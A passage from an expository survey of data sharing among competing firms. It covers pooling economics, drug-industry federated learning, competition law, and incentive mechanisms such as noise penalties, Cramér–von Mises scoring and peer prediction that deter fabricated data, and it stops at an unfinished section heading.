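Robots and self-driving cars produce data as they work, so firms collect data by deploying them. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, model two identical firms that buy machines in two periods. Data from the first period makes the machines more productive in the second. If the output price is fixed, pooling the data always raises profits, though each firm buys too few machines in the first period, just as members of a naive pool collect too few samples.

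Competition changes this result because pooling makes both fleets more productive, and the extra output lowers the price. Tong and Manea first consider fleets of a fixed size. Suppose each firm runs four robots that each produce one unit per day, or 1.25 with pooled data, and the price is 24 minus total output. Without the pool, the firms together sell 8 units at 16, for revenue of 128. With it, they sell 10 at 14, for 140. In a smaller market, where the price is 16 minus total output, pooling lowers revenue from 64 to 60, so neither firm wants it, even though it costs nothing and makes every robot more productive.

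Firms gain from pooling data if it raises the industry's total revenue. This happens when demand is elastic, meaning that a 1% price cut increases sales by more than 1%. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, identical firms always gain from sharing because they can adjust their output when their costs fall. A firm with a fixed fleet has less room to adjust its output, so two such firms of equal size may refuse to share.

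Tong and Manea also solved the model numerically with firms choosing their own fleets. When customers were price-sensitive, the gain from pooling stayed positive and rose slightly as more firms competed. In a market heading towards saturation, the gain shrank as firms joined. Where extra output mainly pushed the price down, the gain was negative for any number of firms. Tong and Manea conclude that laws forcing every industry to share such data would be a mistake, especially for necessities, which people buy in similar amounts whatever the price. That advice depends on whether the law is meant to help firms or customers. In the example with the smaller market, pooling gives customers 10 units at a price of 6 instead of 8 units at a price of 8.

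### Spoiling what a rival receives

A firm can also agree to share and then send data that is less useful than it looks. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that each want an accurate model for themselves and inaccurate ones for their rivals. Each firm sends its estimate to a server, which averages the estimates and returns the result. A firm may add random noise to its estimate before sending it.

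Suppose two firms each have an estimate with a squared error of 1. If both report honestly, the average of their estimates has an error of 0.5. If firm A adds noise with a variance of 4 to its submission, firm B receives an average with an error of 1.5, which is worse than its own estimate. Firm A knows what noise it added, so it can subtract it and still have an error of 0.5. Adding noise always hurts B and never hurts A, so A has no reason to limit it, and B has the same incentive. Dorner and colleagues show that rational rivals manipulate their submissions so heavily that nobody learns anything. They propose charging each firm according to how far its submission is from the others', a kind of comparison covered in the next section.

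If a firm adds independent noise to each of a thousand records, most of the noise cancels when the recipient averages them. Colin-Mourre and colleagues leave noisy sharing out of their model for a related reason, that a recipient of several noisy copies can estimate the noise and recover most of the underlying pattern. A firm does more damage by shifting all its records in the same direction, because averaging doesn't remove the shift.

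### What drug makers have done

The theory predicts that competitors will share when their products differ, their datasets are of similar size and the prediction task is hard. Drug discovery meets the first and last conditions fairly well, since patents keep rival drugs distinct and laboratory measurements are scarce compared with the number of possible molecules.

From 2019 to 2022, ten drug companies in the MELLODDY project trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. *MELLODDY* (2022) puts their combined data at more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. The project used federated learning, so no company handed over its records. The companies jointly trained the shared part of a neural network, which learned to represent molecules, and each kept a private part that predicted the results of its own tests. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated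 Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how the platform added together the companies' training updates in a way that hid each one's contribution. This protects trade secrets, but it would also make it harder to identify a company that sent bad updates.

All ten companies got better models, though the gains were small. A 2026 review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, reports that the joint model closed about 4% of the gap between the companies' own models and a perfect score on yes-or-no predictions, and 2% on numerical ones. A model that scored 0.70 out of 1 would reach about 0.71. For the number of molecules a model could classify with confidence, the review reports a median improvement of 12%. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a chemist whose former supervisor led the project, puts it at 5.5% and notes that most of the additional predictions were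 that a molecule would be inactive. Gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug. Companies may also lose the least by sharing these results, since a rival gains little by repeating a known failure.

Each company in MELLODDY was rewarded with an improved version of its own models, regardless of how much data it contributed. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), former AstraZeneca scientist Andrew Buchanan says that companies with a lot of data got little out and those with little data got more. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, a review of research on predicting how the body handles drugs, reports that even large contributors benefited. These accounts can both be true. Every company improved, but the common model adds less for a company that already has a lot of data,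 and that company helps its rivals the most. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, this imbalance makes the larger firm refuse to share. Some large companies joined MELLODDY anyway, perhaps because their measurements stayed private and because the project was, as Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca told Amsen, an experiment to understand the technology.

A newer group, whose members contributed more similar amounts of data, had much larger gains. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly tuned OpenFold3, an open model that predicts the structure of a protein together with a drug molecule bound to it. Each contributed several thousand private structures, according to *Federated Learning* by Apheris, the company that runs the project. They also used federated learning, so they did not exchange structures. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that on 1,056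 structures kept out of training, the share of drug molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%.

A company deciding whether to share its structures mainly needs to know whether the joint model beats one it could tune on those structures alone. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the joint model also beat all of these single-company models. The figures come from Apheris, which organised the network and sells the technology.

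Only the companies that take part receive the model, and they own its weights. This gives them an advantage over firms that stay out, although Amsen had reported in April 2026 that the work would improve the public tool for everyone. Three of the five members, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, have since joined AstraZeneca in training a second model, which predicts how tightly drug molecules bind to proteins. Their decision to do so is the best evidence that members found the first project worthwhile.

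Drug companies may also cooperate because they share a stronger rival. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that they fund open models to avoid depending on Google, whose DeepMind laboratory developed AlphaFold. However, *Coopetition Against an Amazon* (2020), which models retailers that predict what each customer wants, shows that small competitors sometimes share less data when they face a dominant firm. If the dominant firm already offers a customer the right product, a small retailer gains less from learning what that product is.

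Other arrangements control who joins. Eli Lilly's TuneLab gives companies access to some of Lilly's models and in return trains those models on the companies' data. Lilly interviews applicants about how rigorous their science is, and had accepted about 50 of more than 600 when Amsen wrote. Engkvist suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish it. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that does this for data on how proteins interact with small molecules. Public data improves every competitor's model, so it suits early research that no company expects to sell.

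### What competition law allows

Competition law limits exchanges that would help rivals coordinate. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat swapping plans for future prices or output as one of the most serious restrictions. Sharing technical data, old data or data too aggregated to reveal any one firm's conduct carries much less risk. The guidelines advise letting members of a data pool see only their own data and the combined results, and giving firms that need the pool to compete access on equal terms.

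In the United States, agreements on prices are illegal outright, while courts usually judge an exchange of information by its effects. Joint research ventures that register with the government face lower damages if they lose in court. In December 2024, the two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving firms with less official guidance.

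The US Justice Department has also acted against a model trained on competitors' data. It sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords, for using confidential data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would let RealPage train its models on such data only once it is at least twelve months old. The drug makers' projects raise fewer concerns because they involve chemistry rather than prices. But a list of the proteins a company is testing would reveal its research plans, so keeping test results private in MELLODDY reduced the legal risk as well as protecting trade secrets.

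## Detecting fabricated data in pools without payments

An operator that cannot pay firms to be honest still controls their access to each other's data, which they all want. In the pool Chen and colleagues designed, the more a firm's submission disagrees with the others', the more noise the operator adds to the data it sends that firm.

Simple checks are not enough, because a firm can build its fakes from genuine records. In the sixteen-firm pool, each firm should collect 25 records, and the records have a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a firm collects only five, averages them, and adds 20 more drawn from a normal distribution with that average and a standard deviation of 10. Its batch has the right size, spread and shape. Its only fault is its average, which is based on five genuine records and so typically misses the true mean by about 4.8, compared with 2 for an honest batch.

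The operator does not know the true mean, but it can compare the batch with the other 375 records. If it rejected every batch whose average differed from theirs by more than 4.1, it would turn away about one honest firm in twenty and still accept six in ten of these fakes. A harsh enough penalty might deter faking, but it would also penalize honest firms with unlucky batches. Chen and colleagues instead increase the penalty gradually as the batch and the other records disagree more.

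### Adding noise in proportion to disagreement

The operator deals with each firm separately. It draws 25 of the other firms' 375 records at random and gives them to the firm unchanged. It then measures the gap between the average of this clean sample and the average of the firm's submission. Finally, it adds random noise to each of the remaining 350 records, returns them as well, and tells the firm how much noise it added:

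noise variance = α² × (average of submission − average of clean sample)²

The operator compares the submission with the clean sample as a substitute for the true mean, which would be the ideal comparison. A clean sample of 25 records is enough because the firm's own average is no more precise than the average of that sample. The multiplier α depends on the number of firms, the cost of a record and the variance. In the sixteen-firm example, it is about 6.6.

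A firm must submit its data before it sees the clean sample. Its best guess of the sample's average is the average of its own genuine records, so any alteration that shifts the submitted average increases the expected gap between that average and the clean sample's. Padding doesn't help either, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of records. Chen and colleagues prove that no alteration beats submitting the data unchanged, even if the alteration depends on what the firm found.

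The choice of α determines how many records a firm collects. More genuine records bring its average closer to the truth, which shrinks the gap and the noise. Chen and colleagues choose the α at which the 25th record is worth exactly what it costs to collect. The table shows what one firm gets in the example if the other fifteen are honest.

| Genuine records collected | Average noise variance | Error | Collection cost | Total loss |
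|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,044 | 1.23 | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| 15 | 464 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 348 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 261 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A firm that collects nothing and submits numbers centred 10 away from the true mean loses about 3, more than the 2 it would lose by working alone. Under the threshold rule, it lost only 0.27 by doing the same.

### Why the firm's estimator matters

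A firm can best combine its own records, the clean sample and the noisy records into one estimate by weighting each record by one over its variance. The weight is 1/100 for the firm's own records and the clean ones, and 1/(100 + noise variance) for the noisy ones. If the noise variance is 1,000, the weighted average has an error of 1.2, compared with 2 from using the 50 noise-free records alone and 2.4 from a plain average of all 400 records.

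The operator has to assume that firms will use the best method, the weighted average. If it expected them to take a plain average, it would overestimate the harm from noise and add less of it to keep the pool attractive. A firm could then quietly switch to the weighted average and collect fewer records, because a large gap would do it little harm.

Proving that the weighted average is best was difficult because the amount of noise depends on the same data that the firm is combining. The clean sample makes the proof possible because the firm can see those 25 records and work out the gap, so the noise level gives it no new information about the true mean.

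### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that collecting and reporting data honestly is a Nash equilibrium, that every firm does at least as well as it would alone, and that the firms' total loss is at most twice the lowest possible. In the example, each firm's loss is 0.89, which is 1.78 times the optimum of 0.5. This ratio approaches 2 as the pool grows, while the naive pool's ratio rises without limit.

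The extra loss comes from the noise. Under accuracy shaping, the server never has to impose the threatened penalty, but here the averages of two honest firms differ by chance, so every honest firm receives noisy records and its error is 0.64 instead of 0.25. Pools of four or fewer firms do not need the noise, because a naive pool wastes little at that size, so Chen and colleagues' operator returns all the records to them.

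The operator can avoid most of this waste if firms have to use the estimate it gives them, as when a server installs a model on a firm's devices. Firms then cannot reprocess the data, and the mechanism designed by Chen and colleagues can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The mechanism fails once firms can build their own estimates.

The main result assumes that the operator knows the variance of the data and the cost of a record, and that no firm has any other information about the mean. A firm that already expected the mean to be near some value would do best to shift its records slightly towards that value before submitting them. For data that are not normal but have bounded variance, honesty is only approximately the best choice, though the approximation improves as more firms join.

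Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. All the firms could add the same constant to their records and subtract it from their final estimates. Their losses would be unchanged, but an outsider who used the pooled data would get the wrong answer.

### Firms with different costs

The sixteen firms all pay the same amount per record. When costs differ, the cheapest way to fill a pool is for the firm with the lowest cost to collect everything, but that firm may then do worse than it would alone. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three firms that pay 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per record. The table lists the firms in order of cost, and its figures assume that they follow instructions.

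| Division of work | Records collected | Loss of each firm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 55, 39, 32 | 3.63, 5.14, 6.32 | 15.1 |
| Lowest total loss | 95, 0, 0 | 4.19, 1.05, 1.05 | 6.3 |
| Lowest total loss with no firm worse off than alone | 71, 7, 0 | 3.63, 1.72, 1.28 | 6.6 |
| Largest product of gains | 35, 23, 16 | 2.50, 2.89, 2.92 | 8.3 |
| Equal losses | 41, 21, 14 | 2.69, 2.69, 2.69 | 8.1 |

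Clinton and colleagues use the third division as their standard of efficiency. It is hardly fair, because the firm with the lowest costs does most of the work and gains nothing from joining. The last two divisions, which come from bargaining theory, spread the gains more evenly but at a higher total cost.

However the operator divides data collection among the firms, it must be able to check what they submit. If the cheapest firm submits 71 records, the operator has only seven from other firms to compare them with. Clinton and colleagues therefore adjust the plan before anyone collects data. If a firm's loss working alone would be at most four times its planned loss, the operator tells it to collect as much as it would alone and returns only the average of its own records, so the firm has no reason to cheat. Among the remaining firms, the operator raises the quotas of those due to collect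 a very small share, so that their submissions are large enough to check.

A firm with no quota receives the other firms' average, since it has submitted nothing to check. Every other firm gets an estimate made with the noise rule, using a value of α specific to that firm. The operator calculates the firm's weighted average and returns that instead of the records.

When sharing under the original plan leaves every firm better off on each quantity it wants to estimate, the total loss is at most eight times the standard, which is a loose bound. In the three-firm example, the adjusted plan has the two cheaper firms collect 55 and 39 records, as they would alone, and receive nothing from the others. Only the third firm gains. It collects nothing, receives the average of the others' 94 records, and loses about 1.06 instead of the 6.32 it would lose alone. The total loss is about 9.8, compared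 with 6.6 under the original plan and 15.1 without a pool. Larger pools have more to gain, because the planned loss falls further below the loss from working alone.

If the condition fails, the firm with the lowest cost collects as much data as it would alone, and the others use its average without collecting any themselves. The total loss can then be up to √m times the standard, where m is the number of firms. Clinton and colleagues prove that for some sets of costs, no mechanism can avoid a loss that grows at this rate.

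The same method extends to the fairer divisions. If the condition holds for the division the firms have agreed on, each firm's loss is at most eight times the loss it was promised. The firms can also estimate several averages at once, with different costs for each. A hospital with many diabetes patients and few cancer patients could then supply records on diabetes and receive estimates about cancer.

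### Comparing whole distributions

Two different datasets can have the same average. Suppose one firm submits the values 2 and 3 and the others hold 1 and 4. Both averages are 2.5, so a rule that compares only averages would not detect the difference.

The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, compares the whole distribution. For each value in the combined data, it takes the share of each dataset at or below that value and squares the difference between the two shares. With n records in one dataset and k in the other, the statistic is

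nk/(n + k)² × the sum of the squared differences.

In the example, the shares are 0 and 0.5 at the value 1, and 1 and 0.5 at the value 3. They are equal at the values 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 0.5, and the statistic is 0.125.

Statisticians designed two-sample tests to compare honest samples, and a firm may be able to lower its score by altering its data. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, change the Cramér-von Mises test to prevent this. To score a firm, the operator draws one record at random from the other firms' data and finds the share of their remaining records at or below it. The operator then predicts that share from the firm's submission. The firm's penalty is the squared error of the prediction, a number between 0 and 1.

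The prediction starts from a published prior, which gives the probability of each possible distribution before anyone sees data. The operator updates this prior as if the firm's submission were genuine. If it is genuine, the result is the best prediction anyone could make from the firm's data. Any other submission makes the prediction worse on average.

For example, suppose that every record is a zero or a one, and a firm has ten records, eight of them ones. If the operator draws a zero, it predicts the share of zeros among the other firms' records. Using the prior from Clinton and colleagues' simulation, the operator predicts 33% from the firm's ten records and the drawn zero. If the firm adds ten invented records in the same proportions, the operator treats them as real evidence and predicts 28%. The firm's real records do not justify a prediction that low, so its expected penalty rises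 by about 0.003.

If firms draw their records from the same distribution, whatever its shape, honesty is an exact Nash equilibrium under this mechanism for any prior. Each additional genuine record reduces the expected penalty as long as it still changes the operator's beliefs. For continuous data, an honest firm's expected penalty is at most (1/m + 1/n)/6, where m is the number of its own records and n is the number from other firms. With 100 records compared against 1,000, this bound is about 0.002.

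Images and text have no natural order, so the operator runs each item through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers. The operator then calculates a penalty for each position in the list and averages the penalties. A fake that differs from genuine data only in ways the network does not pick up would pass. Clinton and colleagues say no single way of turning items into numbers is best in every case.

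### Without a prior

Nobody can write down a sensible prior for English sentences, so a simpler version of the mechanism replaces the prediction with the share of the firm's own records that are at or below the drawn one. Honesty is then only approximately the firm's best strategy. Clinton and colleagues prove that lying can reduce a firm's expected penalty by at most a quarter of (1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of its own records and m is the number of other firms' records.

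That guarantee is weak. In the paper's test with 100 firms holding 500 sentences each, the limit on what a firm can gain by lying is about 0.0005, while an honest firm's penalty averaged 0.0003. Since a penalty cannot fall below zero, lying could not have reduced that average by more than 0.0003. The theorem shows that honest firms receive very small penalties, but not that liars receive larger ones. The operator can tighten the limit by mixing some of the other firms' records into a firm's own before counting, but this also reduces the firm's influence on its own score.

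The evidence that a firm does worse by lying therefore comes from experiments. These used photographs of flowers and questions that people had written about Wikipedia articles. One firm doubled its dataset with fakes while the rest were honest. It made the fake flowers with a small image generator and the fake questions by prompting Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, with its genuine questions.

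| Data | Genuine items held by the firm | Penalty if honest | Penalty with fakes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| Questions | 2,500 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| Flower images | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

The fabricated data raised the penalty about fourfold for 500 questions and about sixteenfold in the other two cases. Three ordinary measures, including the difference in averages and the original Cramér–von Mises test, also gave the faker a higher penalty on both kinds of data, so these experiments do not show that the new method is better.

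In simulations with binary data, each ordinary measure rewarded at least one way of inventing records, either flipping a fair coin or copying the proportions in the firm's own data. The version with a prior penalised both. The measures that failed include the difference in averages, which Chen and colleagues use for normally distributed data.

The generators in the text and image tests were both small, and the firm used only one simple method with each. A more capable model, tuned on the firm's real data, would probably produce fakes that are harder to tell apart from that data.

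Clinton and colleagues also adapt the penalty to a pool without payments. The operator trains a model for each firm on a random selection of the others' data, without adding noise, and selects less data for firms with higher penalties. It scales the selections so that an honest firm receives, on average, the midpoint between the value of its own data and the value of everyone else's. If a firm's own data are worth 1 to it and the others' data are worth 3, it receives 2 on average.

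This pool rewards firms for submitting data they already hold but does not account for the cost of collecting it. To set the scale, the operator must also know how much genuine data each firm has, which a dishonest firm would misstate.

### Honest firms that look like liars

All of these comparisons treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. Suppose that one of the sixteen firms is a hospital whose patients really average 5 higher than everyone else's. In Chen and colleagues' pool, the noise variance on its data averages about 1,440, which is four times the usual amount and more than a firm with only five genuine records would get. Collecting more data barely helps, because it makes the difference clearer. With a thousand records, the hospital's noise variance would still be about 1,270.

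Dorner and colleagues, who use a similar comparison in their study of competitors that spoil each other's estimates, acknowledge that honest participants with unusual data may pay large penalties or stay out. They address this partly with a proof that allows the firms' averages to differ, as long as every firm wants to know the average across all of them, and partly with a simulation. The simulation trained a model on handwriting from many people, with money penalties for disagreement. When everyone was honest, 90% of participants paid less than 0.006 on average, about a seventh of the damage that one group did to the model by adding heavy noise.

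Many firms want a model that suits their own customers, which gives those with unusual data a reason to exaggerate. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows this for firms that do not compete and care only about their own accuracy. Suppose four hospitals have averages of 12, 8, 8 and 8, and a server returns the overall average, 9. If the first hospital reports 24, the server returns 12, which matches that hospital's true average but is further from the others'. A penalty for disagreement would discourage this, but it would also punish the hospital for honestly reporting 12. Chakarov and colleagues use payments to limit the exaggeration.

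### Firms that ignore the pool's answer

Dorner and colleagues also have a scheme without payments, in which the server adds noise to the estimate it returns to a firm according to how far the firm's submission was from the average. The noise only punishes a firm that wants accurate data back. Dorner and colleagues originally gave a theorem that this scheme makes honesty an equilibrium among competitors, but they found an error in it while using a language model to help formalise their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

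A competitor can ignore the server's estimate and use only its own data. The noise then does not affect it, so it can send heavily distorted estimates to damage its rivals. The corrected theorem assumes that each firm gives the server's estimate at least some weight. Dorner and colleagues argue that this condition is mild when the noise level is high enough, since a firm only has to want to improve its own estimate slightly.

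The operator must also be able to see each submission, which the platform in MELLODDY, the drug makers' joint project, could not do.

### Collusion and dishonest majorities

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one firm acting alone. Suppose eight of the sixteen firms jointly collect 25 records and each submits all 25, with small changes to hide the copying. Each batch is as accurate as an honest one, so the eight firms face no more noise than the others and each spends an eighth as much on collection. The operator believes it has 400 independent records, but the error of their average, before any noise is added, is about 1.1 instead of 0.25.

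Dorner and colleagues note that a large enough coalition can shift the average, so that honest firms become the outliers. One firm could do the same by joining under enough names. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) excludes this by assuming that each participant submits only one dataset.

If all the other firms invent their data, the supposedly clean sample is invented too, and a firm gains nothing by being honest. Dorner and colleagues reply that firms would struggle to coordinate on a particular lie, while honesty is the obvious thing to expect. They also point out that dishonest equilibria leave the group worse off. However, they cite an earlier experiment in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though honesty was an equilibrium.

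A mechanism could instead make honesty each firm's best strategy whatever the others do. But Clinton and colleagues, in their paper on unequal costs, prove that without payments such a mechanism leaves every firm with at least half the loss it would have alone. In the sixteen-firm example, that is a loss of at least 1, compared with 0.89 under the noise rule.

An operator with trustworthy data of its own can do better by holding back a sample, called a validation set, and scoring each submission by how much it improves predictions of that sample. Sim and colleagues argue that some information, such as this set, must stay hidden from participants. A coalition cannot shift a sample it has never seen, and an honest participant with unusual data can still score well if the data help to predict the sample.

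## Paying contributors whose data cannot be checked against the truth

A hidden validation set helps only an operator that already has trustworthy data, and many buyers want data because they have none. A biased test set also gives sellers a reason to slant their data towards it, as Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020) point out in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*.

A buyer without a test set can compare contributors' submissions with each other. Pools without payments return worse data to firms whose submissions disagree with the rest. A buyer can instead adjust what it pays each firm based on the comparison.

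### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes peer prediction, a method of paying for reports that nobody can verify, such as product reviews. The payer uses one reviewer's report to forecast what another reviewer will say, and pays the first reviewer according to how accurate the forecast is.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Reviewers have a good experience with a high-quality product 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time. A reviewer who has a good experience should therefore expect a 71% chance that another reviewer will have one too. After a bad experience, that chance is still 54%. Rewarding reviewers for agreeing would fail here, because a reviewer with a bad experience would expect the other to say "good" and would say "good" too.

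The payer instead scores its forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other reviewer said. Under this rule, a forecaster earns the highest average score by stating the probabilities it believes, and this remains true if the payer multiplies the score by a positive number or adds a constant. Multiplying by $10 and adding $12.50 gives the following payments.

| A reviewer's report | Payment if the other says "good" | Payment if the other says "bad" |
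|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $9.10 | $0.07 |
| "Bad" | $6.26 | $4.83 |

A reviewer who had a bad experience expects $5.59 from admitting it and $4.90 from saying "good". One who had a good experience expects $6.49 from honesty and $5.85 from lying. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Reviewers don't have to calculate anything, but they must trust the payer's arithmetic. The payer needs to know the 85%, the 45% and the even odds, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past ratings.

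Reviewers also need a reason to try the product. In the example, an honest reviewer expects $6.18 before trying it, only 24 cents more than the $5.94 expected by one who says "good" without trying it. If trying the product costs a dollar, the payer has to multiply the scores by a little more than four, which widens the gap between the best and worst payments from $9 to over $37. A large enough multiplier always exists, but reviewers who dislike risk may not accept the gamble.

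### When everyone gives the same answer

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "good". If both reviewers do this, each receives $9.10, which is $2.92 more than honest reviewers get on average. A reviewer who switched to "bad" would get only $6.26. The payer therefore spends more than it would on honest reports and gets no information.

Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005 that, with two people and one yes-or-no question, any payment scheme that asks only for the answer and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues describe this result in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016).

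One way to pay these contributors is to base payment on how each report compares with everyone else's. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) do this for yes-or-no answers in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. They choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that honest reporting pays more than any other equilibrium. This requires one answer to be more common than the other, because otherwise a group that swaps "yes" and "no" looks exactly like an honest group.

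Another way is to ask about several products. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed paying reviewers 1 when they agree about the same product and charging them 1 when their reports on two different products agree. In the example, honest reviewers agree about the same product 62.5% of the time and about different products 54.5% of the time, so they earn 0.08 on average. Reviewers who always say "good" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Shnayder and colleagues extend the method to questions with more than two answers. Their version guarantees that no joint strategy pays more than honesty, and that answering without looking pays strictly less.

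*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) proposes payments that make honest reporting each person's best strategy, whatever the others do. This result assumes that each person uses the same strategy on every task.

Experiments give mixed evidence on how much the bad equilibria matter. In one that Kong and colleagues describe, online workers told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the workers that honesty was an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study in which uninformative answers were not a problem, possibly because workers had many answers to choose from and could not easily settle on the same one.

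People can also agree by looking at something easier to assess than what they are supposed to judge. Two labelling contractors who run the same records through the same language model will agree on each record, and their answers will vary across records as honest answers do, so asking about several items doesn't expose them. Shnayder and colleagues cite a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth, which requires that the payer can find the truth, even if that is expensive.

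### Buying whole datasets

A dataset contains much more information than a report of "good" or "bad". Yiling Chen and colleagues pay each seller according to the mutual information between its data and everyone else's, which measures how much one dataset reveals about the other. To score a seller, the buyer multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world given the seller's data by its probability given the others' data. It divides each product by the probability it gave that state before seeing any data, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. If all sellers are honest, the average score equals the mutual information.

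Suppose a buyer wants to know which of two drugs, A or B, works better, and starts with no opinion. One seller's records alone would make the buyer 90% sure that A is better. The other sellers' records alone will make the buyer 80% sure of either A or B. If they point to A, the seller's score is log((0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/0.5), or 0.39. If they point to B, it is −0.65. Based on its own records, the seller thinks there is a 74% chance that the others will point to A, so it expects a score of 0.120.

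If the seller submits every record twice, the buyer becomes 98.8% sure of A, and the seller's expected score falls to 0.112. The copies raise the score when the others' data agree with the seller's, but lower it by more when they disagree. Withholding or altering records cannot raise the expected score either, because the score rewards the best forecast of the others' data, and the seller's real records give the best forecast it can make.

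Scores can be negative, so the buyer rescales them into payments ranging from zero to an equal share of its budget. This keeps payments within the budget and means no seller owes money, but it weakens the incentives. If scores in the drug example range from −0.88 to 0.46, the honest seller expects about 75% of the maximum payment, and the duplicator expects only about half a percentage point less. A seller that submits an empty file gets 66%, and one that invents records pointing to A or B at random expects 56%.

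Yiling Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people with no data can earn money by submitting fake data, and can earn more by opening several accounts. They rule out extra accounts by assuming that the buyer can verify identities, but the payments for fake data follow from the promise that no seller ever loses money.

The method also needs an agreed statistical model and datasets that are independent once the unknown quantity is fixed. Datasets from two hospitals that treated the same patients would not meet this condition. When the unknown quantity is the mean of a normal distribution, Yiling Chen and colleagues say the payments penalize copying and withholding but not necessarily other changes. Their formula seems to penalize more than they claim, since shifting the records also worsens the forecast of the other sellers' data and so lowers the expected score.

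For some distributions the scores have no upper or lower limit, so the buyer cannot rescale them to fit a budget. The buyer can buy repeatedly and pay a day late, scoring each seller's data against the others' data from the same day and the next. Clinton and colleagues instead use their penalty based on the Cramér–von Mises test. The penalty has a fixed range, which keeps payments within the budget for any distribution. They also doubt that ordinary peer prediction works for datasets in general, because a seller, unlike a reviewer with one opinion, can submit as many records as it likes.

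### A broker with two contributors

These schemes start with a budget and sellers who already hold their data. In the broker market designed by Keran Chen and colleagues, buyers' payments must cover the cost of collecting data. The buyers want to estimate the mean of a normal distribution. The broker knows the distribution's variance σ², the buyers' valuations and each contributor's cost per record.

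The broker first works out the number of records, N, that would create the most value if the cheapest contributor collected them all. It then asks the cheapest contributor for N − 1 records and the second cheapest for one. That one record lets the broker check the others. Each of the two contributors receives, on average, its collection costs plus a share of the profit proportional to the records it supplies. The broker then adjusts the payment by

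d × (expected squared gap − actual squared gap), with d = c × n²/σ².

The gap is the difference between the averages of the two submissions, c is the contributor's cost per record, and n is the number of records the broker asked it for. A contributor that submits the wrong number of records receives no payment and still owes the penalty. The total that buyers pay changes by the same amount as the total paid to contributors, so the two always balance.

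The value of d makes a contributor want to collect exactly n records, because one more would reduce the expected squared gap by about σ²/n², which is worth c, the cost of the record. Altering the data doesn't help, for the same reason as in the pool without payments.

Suppose Ann collects records at a cost of 1 each and Ben at 1.2, and the standard deviation is 10. The best number of records is 100, and the buyers would together pay 200 for them. If Ann could be trusted to collect all of them, the profit would be 100. The broker instead asks her for 99 and Ben for one, which leaves a profit of 99.8. On average, Ann receives 197.80 and keeps 98.80 after her costs, while Ben receives 2.20 and keeps 1.

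If Ann collects only ten records and invents the other 89 around their average, she saves 89, but her average becomes less accurate and her expected penalty rises by 881.

The drawback is that Ann's payment varies widely. Ben's single record typically misses the mean by about 10, and the broker deducts 98 times the squared gap between his average and Ann's. If the two averages match, Ann receives about 10,100, which the buyers pay for data they value at 200. If the averages differ by 20, Ann owes about 29,100. Even when both are honest, gaps that large occur about once in twenty times, and Ann owes something about three times in ten.

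Keran Chen and colleagues allow negative prices and payments. They note that dividing the work evenly among contributors with equally low costs reduces the swings. The table applies their formula to three ways of dividing the work between Ann and Ben.

| Records from Ann | Records from Ben | Combined profit | Ann's average payment | Standard deviation of Ann's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99.8 | 198 | 14,000 |
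| 90 | 10 | 98 | 178 | 1,270 |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 95 | 140 |

Asking Ben for ten records reduces the contributors' profit by less than 2% and removes nine-tenths of the variation. Any real broker would probably accept that tradeoff.

Ben's incentive is also fragile. His one record costs 1.2, and his d is only 0.012. If he can guess the mean to within about 14, he does better by submitting his guess than by collecting the record. The guarantee excludes this by assuming that contributors know nothing about the mean and judge each strategy by its worst result over all possible means, but someone who collects data for a living usually has a rough idea of the mean.

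### Two limits on any such market

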